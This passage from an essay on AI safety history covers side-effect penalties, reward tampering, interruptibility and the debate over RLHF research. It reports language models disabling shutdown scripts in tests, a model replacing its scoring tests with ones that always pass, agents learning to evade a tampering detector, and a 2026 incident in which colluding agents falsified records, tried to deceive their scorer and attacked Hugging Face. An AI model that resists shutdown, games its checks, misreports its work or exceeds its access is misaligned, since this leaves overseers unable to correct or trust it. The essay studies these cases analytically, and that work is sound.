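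On the tests the paper did include, an agent with no penalty caused a side effect in every episode, and up to three in the largest grid. An agent whose future-task rewards were calculated exactly caused none, but the exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid, which held only three boxes and three coins. A neural network could estimate the rewards on that grid, and the agent then caused about one side effect per episode.

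The project also reflected a disagreement about how to teach agents to avoid side effects. In DeepMind's 2018 agenda, researchers had hoped that a learned reward would handle side effects along with the other specification problems. Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn such a general habit from human feedback, since that would depend on the variety of situations in which people gave feedback. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and suggested that feedback could show which future tasks people care about.

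### Why a summary has no side effects

Neither method was of much use in OpenAI's language experiments. A summary did not affect which post came next, so every later state was equally reachable after a good or a bad summary, and the relative reachability penalty would have been zero for both. An offensive or false summary can hurt a reader, but the fault is in the summary itself, where labelers can see it and mark it down.

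Exploration also carried little risk. A language model explores by writing drafts, which in training went to a reward model or a labeler. Reddy and colleagues needed a special network to show people behavior that had not happened, but with text, a draft that nobody has acted on serves the same purpose. The exception is a system that learns while the public is using it. Ray and colleagues had included such a system among their examples of safe exploration problems, a question-answering system that gives false answers in medical emergencies.

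OpenAI stopped encountering the problems of safe exploration and side effects because they did not arise in the tasks it had chosen, so it need not have judged them unimportant.

### What the laboratories published afterwards

The laboratories did not drop both problems in 2020. When OpenAI released Safety Gym, it was hiring people to work on safe exploration and planned to combine constraints with human preferences. Achiam later helped develop a small change to the Lagrangian method that made training in Safety Gym considerably more stable.

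Other researchers also adopted the benchmark. *GUARD* (2023), a larger test suite for safe RL, builds on Safety Gym and the code from OpenAI's RL course. Ray and colleagues had also wanted researchers to measure cost throughout training, since that is when exploration causes harm, but this practice was adopted less widely. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the finished policy.

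DeepMind researchers continued working on ReQueST for at least two years. In January 2022, a month after the laboratory announced Gopher, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* reported that the method had worked in a three-dimensional simulated world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as is typical in RL. The paper argues that unsafe behavior could fall close to zero if the people who provide the first recordings can avoid danger themselves. It leaves tests on real robots to future work.

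The record on side effects is less clear. The 2020 paper proposed extending future-task rewards to more complex agents and less predictable worlds. DeepMind's 2021 paper on language agents shows that its researchers were still considering the problem when they turned to language, but it doesn't show that they found a way to apply the method there.

### Language models that act

The 2018 paper on relative reachability opens with two examples of unwanted side effects: an agent breaking a vase, and an agent deleting files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. Language models can now delete files unnecessarily too, because developers connect them to email accounts, calendars and command lines, where their actions have effects that last after the model has finished writing.

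*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often this goes wrong. It presents SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains one of four traps: an ambiguous request, a similar object that the agent could change by mistake, a change that can set off others, or an opportunity to do more than the user asked. Some tasks involve independent items, while in others one item depends on another, the effects can reach outsiders, or the work spans several tools. A program then checks the record of the agent's actions to determine whether the agent reached the goal and whether it did anything unauthorized.

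Eleven leading models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in all. In 15.2 percent of the runs (about 336), the model did something it had no permission to do. This happened in 38.8 percent of runs with ambiguous requests, compared with an average of 8.4 percent for the other traps. If these averages weight every run equally, ambiguous requests made up a little under a quarter of the tasks but more than half of the runs with unauthorized actions. Of the runs that reached their goal, 12.8 percent also contained an unauthorized change, so a test that checked only for success would have passed them. Unauthorized actions were about twice as common when items depended on one another or the work involved more than one tool as when the items were independent.

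The tasks contain traps by design, so the 15.2 percent figure does not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The comparison between traps is more informative. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "the meeting with Sam" and the calendar has two such meetings. Canceling the wrong one makes about as many future states unreachable as canceling the right one, so relative reachability would hardly distinguish them. The agent needs to know which meeting the user meant, or to ask. The older penalties are better suited to overreach and chains of unintended changes.

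Other recent tests define the problem differently. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts only harm that an agent works toward in a coordinated way after a harmless request. It excludes errors such as clicking in the wrong place, so it would not count some of the wrong-target changes in SABENCH. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, modifies existing programming tasks by making the instructions vaguer or giving the agent more control, then generates a check for the harm that might result. It keeps each task's original test of correctness, so it measures harm and success separately.

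SABENCH and VeriHarm-Bench score the goal and the damage separately, as the grid worlds and Safety Gym did. SABENCH's checking program could in principle supply the cost that constrained RL needs, though the benchmark only evaluates finished models. The impact penalties have had less influence. VeriHarm-Bench compares itself with other tests of language-model agents, not with relative reachability or future-task rewards.

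OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes this problem in the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Some of its failures were of kinds that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access to the model.

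Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model further to behave well on long tasks, and let users see and control more of the model's work. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because they can add up to something that no single action reveals. The published summary mentions neither cost limits nor impact penalties.

OpenAI also concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so developers have to watch it in use and be able to interrupt it or undo its work. They can restore an edited file from a backup, but they can't undo an email that someone has already read. OpenAI learned of these failures by letting the model act and seeing what went wrong, the same way the agents in Safety Gym learned about hazards.

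## Reward tampering and shutdown

The agents in Safety Gym could break vases but could not tamper with their own reward, because the simulator computed it and delivered it directly. Outside a simulator, the program that computes a reward runs on a physical computer and gets its information from a camera or a person. An agent that can act on its surroundings may be able to interfere with any of these, and also with whatever people use to stop it. DeepMind's researchers studied both possibilities, and most of this work did not involve language.

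### Changing the reward instead of earning it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward process" for everything that produces an agent's reward: the program that calculates it, the information the program receives, and any updates from the user. An agent tampers when it interferes with this process. The CoastRunners boat exploited a badly chosen rule, but this was not tampering because the game counted points as its makers intended. By contrast, a known bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an agent that used it to set its own score would be tampering.

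An agent can also feed the reward program false information without changing the program, as the gardener in the 2017 grid world did by putting a bucket on its head. Everitt and colleagues counted this as tampering, though they noted that it is also a way of gaming the reward, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

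reward = w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either 1 or −1. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent earns points for rocks and loses them for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both weights. But each weight also has its own square on the grid, and the agent reverses the weight's sign by stepping there.

Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock. If it visits the user, it can earn at most 1 point per step, by delivering only the diamond. If it avoids the user and steps once on the diamond weight's square, both weights are 1, and it can earn 2 points per step by delivering both objects. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the second option, even though that result is worth 1 − 1 = 0 by the user's standard.

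A causal influence diagram reveals this incentive without any arithmetic. The grid world has two paths from action to reward:

action → objects on the grid → reward

action → weights → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the upper path. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward, so removing the path through the weights would remove the incentive to change them. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If every arrangement of the grid already earned the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by tampering, even though the path was still there.

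One way to remove the path is to make the agent judge all future arrangements by the weights it has now. Changing the weights then earns it nothing directly. But the new weights will determine what the agent does next, which creates a longer path:

action → weights → later action → objects on the grid → reward

An agent that takes into account that its weights may change will protect its current ones. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered an agent that plans as if it would keep its current goal forever, even though it will adopt whatever weights come next. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the weights, so it passes the user on its way, receives the correct weights and collects the diamond.

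This result assumes that the weights affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could see the weights, an agent might change them to appear more cooperative. Everitt and colleagues worked out what ideal agents would do but did not train any, leaving practical algorithms to later work.

### Feedback made of blocks

In November 2020, two months after OpenAI's summarization paper appeared, six DeepMind researchers, including Everitt, Krakovna, Ngo and Legg, published two papers on tampering. They believed they were the first to run experiments on the incentive to tamper in agents controlled by neural networks.

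*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without a protected reward channel. The agent gets feedback through pairs of blocks in the same room, and the distance between the two blocks in a pair is the number it receives. The agent changes that number if it pushes or throws a block. Moving one block of the pair corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. The software also records the true value, so researchers can measure how far the agent's feedback differs from it.

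The blocks represent anything that carries feedback, including a person. Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might encourage the user to depend on addictive games, because someone with simple, predictable wishes is easier to satisfy and gives higher ratings.

In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An ordinary RL agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and moved them, which changed its reward far more than any apple could.

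### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to train agents that can influence their own feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and does not need to plan ahead.

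In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own rating. A supervisor could avoid this by rating each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval instead draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent takes one, the supervisor rates the other, and training applies the rating only to the rated action.

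Suppose the agent can gather apples, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0. Pushing the block adds 10 to the next rating, whatever is being rated. The policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action rated | True approval | Average rating received, ordinary training | Average rating received, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather apples | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
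| Push a block | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In ordinary training, pushing the block scores 9 points more than gathering apples. With decoupling, the agent pushes the block half the time no matter which action the supervisor is rating, so both ratings rise by 5 points on average and gathering apples stays 1 point ahead.

The general argument for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly, takes one line. Let k be the action rated, δ(k) its true approval, c the corruption caused by the action taken, and g(k) the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is then

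avg[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = avg[δ(k) × g(k)] + avg[c] × avg[g(k)]

The last term is a product of two averages because the agent draws the two actions independently. The average of g(k) is zero because probabilities must add up to 1. The corruption therefore cancels out, and the average update is the same as with honest feedback.

The argument assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when an assistant persuades its user that this very kind of persuasion is helpful. The method also needs a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of actions, including actions the agent never takes.

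In the experiments, a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward supplied the approval. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
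| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a protected reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent probably came from bumping into them by accident. The best decoupled agent disturbed them no more often than that. But most of the improvement over ordinary RL came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead does not go out of its way to reach the blocks, and the approval agents without decoupling tampered only when gathering apples happened to bring them close. Decoupling would matter more in a task where the best route always runs past the feedback mechanism.

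Penalizing the agent for detected tampering failed. The detector caught all tampering in tests on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it eventually learned to tamper undetected, and did so in 46 percent of episodes. OpenAI's 2025 penalty on a language model's stated plans to cheat failed in a similar way.

### Why an agent may learn to avoid being stopped

Kumar and colleagues regarded resistance to shutdown as a form of tampering, but DeepMind's work on shutdown began earlier. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor jobs therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though the operator didn't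 mean to discourage it from going out. If the robot could disable the shutdown button, it could learn to do that instead.

The robot can learn to avoid interruptions without any wish to survive, because interruptions reduce its reward and training strengthens whatever behavior avoids the loss. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They modeled an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's choices, and called an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated takeovers, it eventually learns the behavior that would be best without them.

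Two standard algorithms differ on this point. Both estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next, which they discount by a factor γ:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values going outside at 1 because it uses only the best next action. Sarsa averages over the actions that actually occurred, including shutdowns, and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which replaces the forced action with the one the robot would have chosen.

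The proofs assume that the designer has written a correct reward and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. They also assume that the operator doesn't interrupt the agent every time from the start, because the agent would then never learn what lies beyond the interruption. The chance of an interruption may still rise toward certainty over time. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn in any computable, deterministic world, and they offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

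MIRI (2016) welcomed the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction. But Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and gave policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as an uncertain case. A2C and PPO are both policy search algorithms. A2C learned to press the button that disables interruption in the 2017 grid worlds, and OpenAI used PPO to train GPT-2 and its summarization models.

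### Why the early language models raised neither problem

The lack of a guarantee for PPO did not matter in OpenAI's first language experiments, because the policy could only write a short text before the episode ended. Nothing it wrote could change the reward model's parameters or prevent researchers from stopping the program.

Kumar and colleagues listed conditions that make tampering more or less likely, and the summarization project had several that make it less likely. The policy could not access the reward program, and people labeled summaries in batches between training runs. Kumar and colleagues thought that learning from data collected beforehand limits an agent's opportunities to tamper, but that alternating between collection and training restores some of them.

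The policy could still affect the labelers through the summaries they read. Kumar and colleagues expected tampering to be harder to avoid in tasks that require talking with the supervisor than in tasks that require moving objects, so in this respect language was riskier. But OpenAI's labelers saw isolated summaries of a few dozen words, so a model had little opportunity to change their preferences.

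### Language models that can reach their scorers

Developers later trained language models to write and run programs, and some of these models could access the files that determined their scores. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models altered files that defined their reward function, but notes that the actual training did not use those files. The experiment therefore shows that a model may alter such files when it can, but not that training rewarded tampering and made it more frequent.

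*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) covers that missing step. It describes an experiment that trained a model on coding tasks by RL and deliberately let it change the tests used to score its programs. The model learned to replace the tests with ones that always passed. This was tampering in Everitt's sense, since the model changed the reward process itself and training rewarded it for doing so. The paper presents the setup as a stress test, not as normal practice, and notes that developers would usually find it simpler not to let the model edit the tests.

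Withholding permission does not protect the labelers' choices. *Alignment Tampering* is mainly about models that influence the preference data used to train them. For instance, if a model's better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, labelers who choose on quality will also choose the promotion, and the reward model may learn to reward it. This can happen even if the model does not know that it is in training. Unlike the agents in REALab, which simply raise their reward, the model ends up reinforcing a particular bias.

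### Tests of shutdown in language models

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, tested whether language models would let someone turn them off. They gave each model a series of simple questions to answer on a computer. Partway through, the model was told that asking for the next question would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued the task.

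The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly explicit versions, the last of which told the model to allow the shutdown and prioritize this over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Grok 4 instead resisted more often, rising from 93 percent of the time to 97 percent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general rules, than one in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising because developers use the system prompt for the most important rules.

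DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were confused about what their instructions required. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test. The model seemed to treat finishing the questions as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

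This explains Gemini's behavior well, but it can't account for every model, because some continued to resist shutdown under Palisade's most explicit instruction. In a comment on *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, one reader distinguished a narrow tendency to stay running to finish a current task from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and found little evidence of the general tendency in this case. Either tendency would make it harder for an operator to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

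The results also varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that for twelve of the thirteen models, most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It accepts that some current systems resist in some situations, but questions whether this supports the much stronger prediction that future systems will resist when doing so would result in an existential catastrophe.

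Orseau and Armstrong analyzed a robot that had to be shut down many times before it learned to avoid shutdown, whereas the models in Palisade's tests reacted as soon as they read that a shutdown was coming. An algorithm that ignores past interruptions would not necessarily prevent this reaction, because a model can work out from the warning alone that it won't finish its task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

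The largest known case of agents trying to manipulate their own scoring occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

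OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

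The agents had found a general way to produce the codes within hours, so they did not need to steal answers. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained by cheating, so they spent days working on ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, and the codes alone would probably have earned a passing score.

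The agents tried to alter the scoring process, the records of their own actions, and the software they were supposed to attack. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, altering the scoring process would be tampering with the reward function, and falsifying the records would be tampering with its input. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained deliberate falsification, all of it small in scale. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The incident therefore does not fit the simple picture of a single agent maximizing its own reward, since such an agent would have had little reason to take that risk.

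In a shorter summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and computing resources they could share. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

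These conclusions rest on about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their behavior. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, but they said they had noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period around the attack, so the report does not show how training produced these habits. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had already been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

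Everitt and colleagues had considered isolating the reward process to protect it, but doubted that this would keep working as agents became more capable. At OpenAI, the isolation between agents failed first, through a shared software service that OpenAI had provided for ordinary work. It is also unclear whether decoupled approval would have helped. Its guarantee covers corruption that raises all ratings equally, but many of these agents aimed to make their own cheating look legitimate.

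## The dispute over whether the move served safety

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were language models built at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano and his colleagues had trained GPT-2 on human preferences. A month later, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers had helped the leading companies push toward AGI in the name of safety. Christiano had already answered similar criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and stood by his reasons for doing the research.

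### Basic methods before harder ones

Since 2015, Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to favor the actions they rated highly. He expected this method to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start working on those problems.

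By Christiano's account, the move to language began earlier than the publications suggest. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an older type of language model, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first version of amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that they should work with language models, and in 2018 he started the larger team that produced the GPT-2 paper. The plan therefore existed before OpenAI had a language model worth selling, which supports the researchers' claim that they chose language for the sake of supervision.

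Christiano gave several reasons for starting with RLHF, the simple method. He expected few people to work on a problem that RLHF couldn't solve if nobody had tried RLHF or seen the problem occur. He thought some older alignment research was needed only if RLHF required too many labels, so it made sense to find out whether it did. Debate and recursive reward modeling also depend on learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. And if safety researchers avoided everything that makes AI useful, they would have no engineering experience when they needed to build something more complicated.

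The case for making the models larger was separate. Dario Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to a passage Ngo quotes from Hao's *Empire of AI*. Amodei also said that OpenAI looked for systems with some of the opportunities and difficulties of AGI, so that it would be better prepared for AGI itself. Ngo also quotes Irving's recollection, from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger."

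Later experience partly supports them. In a comment on his own post, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and splitting tasks into parts to start working in interesting ways on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Supervision research of this kind did need much stronger models. But he also concluded that, since most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3, safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to small models. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had done little good.

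### Conflicting accounts of who wanted larger models

Ngo quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favored "aggressive scaling" and that this scaling set off a destabilizing race. Ngo says the passage refers to scaling up GPT-2, which Christiano told him he had not supported. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it.

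Christiano's denial is second-hand and came years after the events, and his 2023 post doesn't settle the matter. In it, he calls language models the most important domain for studying RLHF, and he counts his involvement in early language model training when he estimates how much he sped up AI. But a researcher can want to train the available language models on human feedback without wanting the company to build larger ones. In the comments, he said the big argument for harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, not about RLHF.

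If so, Amodei's decisions matter more than Christiano's. According to Ngo, Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, so safety research was probably not his only reason. Ngo also accused him of being unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which did much to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. Ngo retracted this accusation after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

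### Ngo's and Krueger's objections

Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done little differently in the series of papers that ended with InstructGPT. He notes that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, yet the papers added RL because it performed better. Researchers had described RLHF as a first step toward better supervision, but Ngo thinks they largely never took the next step.

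The separation was less complete than this suggests. Christiano's team also ran the debates between people, and its book summaries were a simple test of splitting a task into parts. One commenter reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and usually a severe critic of such work, had praised the 2020 summarization paper. Another explained that Yudkowsky liked its measurement of over-optimization. Ngo replied that this moved him a little toward seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

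His argument is more convincing for later projects. In 2021, John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment research, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. Ngo says that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and that someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter then on OpenAI's RL team recalled arguing at the time that the honesty argument was obviously poor.

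Ngo's main charge is that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want can't be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, and he includes himself among those who avoided criticizing OpenAI while working there. But the evidence for self-deception is mostly the pattern of decisions, and researchers who sincerely believed Christiano's arguments would have made many of the same decisions.

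The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In a comment on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Ngo wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, "to behave in low-integrity ways".

David Krueger, who helped write DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modeling, objects on technical grounds. He wrote in 2026 that these methods do little to solve the problem of assurance, which is how to establish that a system deserves trust, and that he had insisted the agenda point out this limitation. For example, evaluators' approval of the 2017 robot hand was no evidence that it had grasped anything. Krueger thinks alignment methods made AI reliable enough to be very useful but not reliable enough to be safe.

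Christiano accepts part of this. He warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and wrote that if the whole approach could not work, most of the benefits he claimed would not be real. He considers it an open question whether the approach can work. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible that a trained system would deceive its overseers despite simple countermeasures, but can't justify 90 percent confidence that it would.

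In the comments on Ngo's post, Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, defended the researchers for working on RLHF before debate. He argued that if a team had tried debate first and it had seemed to succeed, the team could not have told whether the debate had helped or only the human labels that came with it. This is a good reason for studying them in that order, but it does not show that companies had to put RLHF into products.

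Marks agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but said Ngo had assumed that its benefits were close to zero. Other commenters thought it implausible that safety researchers had left alignment worse off, at any given level of AI capability, than it would have been without them. But some thought alignment would be further along if the same people had refused to work on capabilities.

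### Whether useful chatbots needed human feedback

The charge that RLHF sped up AI depends largely on how important RLHF was to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Christiano wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well. He also commented that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it "via supervised learning on good dialogs". He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

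Ngo calls this suspect. He cites OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which reported that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. In a bracketed note, he says the larger model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, citing a chart in the paper.

That note is wrong. The chart includes a supervised model of that size only as the baseline, and plots how often labelers preferred each model's answers to the baseline's. Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that they also preferred it to the large supervised model. Because InstructGPT's own training began with imitation, comparing it with a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger measures the combined effect of supervised training and RL, and can't show what RL added.

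Other results in the same paper support Ngo better. GPT-3's answers were the worst. A carefully written prompt improved them, supervised training on examples from the same project improved them further, and RL on human comparisons improved them again. At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time and to GPT-3 with a good prompt about 71 percent of the time. RL added something that supervised training had not, but a better prompt and supervised training had already closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

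Ngo also relayed Elizabeth Barnes's caution that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of the labelers who judged it, and he agreed that correcting for this might shrink the advantage considerably. The correction is probably small for the comparison with GPT-3, because labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. None of these experiments tested Christiano's claim about the public's reaction, or what supervised training could achieve if a company spent its whole labeling budget on good conversations.

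Commenters on Christiano's post looked for a cleaner test by comparing two models that OpenAI sold before ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used RL to train only text-davinci-003, and Christiano saw only modest differences between the two. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, by imitating the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If the models were nearly equal, that would suggest that RL was unnecessary, but not that human feedback was. The two models may also have had different pretraining data.

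Oliver Habryka argued in the same comments that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Ngo uses the same example and states as fact that Microsoft had not used RLHF, but Habryka presented this as Gwern's guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. People were also planting text on web pages for it to find. Sydney therefore can't show how well careful supervised training would have worked.

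The example raises a possible benefit that average ratings could miss. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which matters to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Demis Hassabis would probably agree that this mattered. In a remark from Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, he said of DeepMind's Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots clearly better and perhaps easier to release, but it does not establish that a popular chatbot was impossible without RLHF.

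### How much sooner, and whether others would have done it

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about \$10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment and put the total at \$200 billion to \$500 billion a year, which made the increase 2 to 5 percent. Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. These are all rough personal estimates from early 2023, and the ChatGPT estimates concern the release of a product of which RLHF was only one part.

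Christiano also thought that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Habryka objected that no independent laboratory had done so in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Anthropic had used the method, but many of its staff came from OpenAI, and Irving had brought the same experience to DeepMind. Christiano answered that Schulman would have done something equally good, and Habryka replied that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. The most likely replacements for the safety researchers were thus often other safety researchers, so the argument that someone else would have done the work is a weak defense of the group as a whole. It remains plausible over a longer period, because companies would eventually have had strong commercial reasons to develop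 the method.

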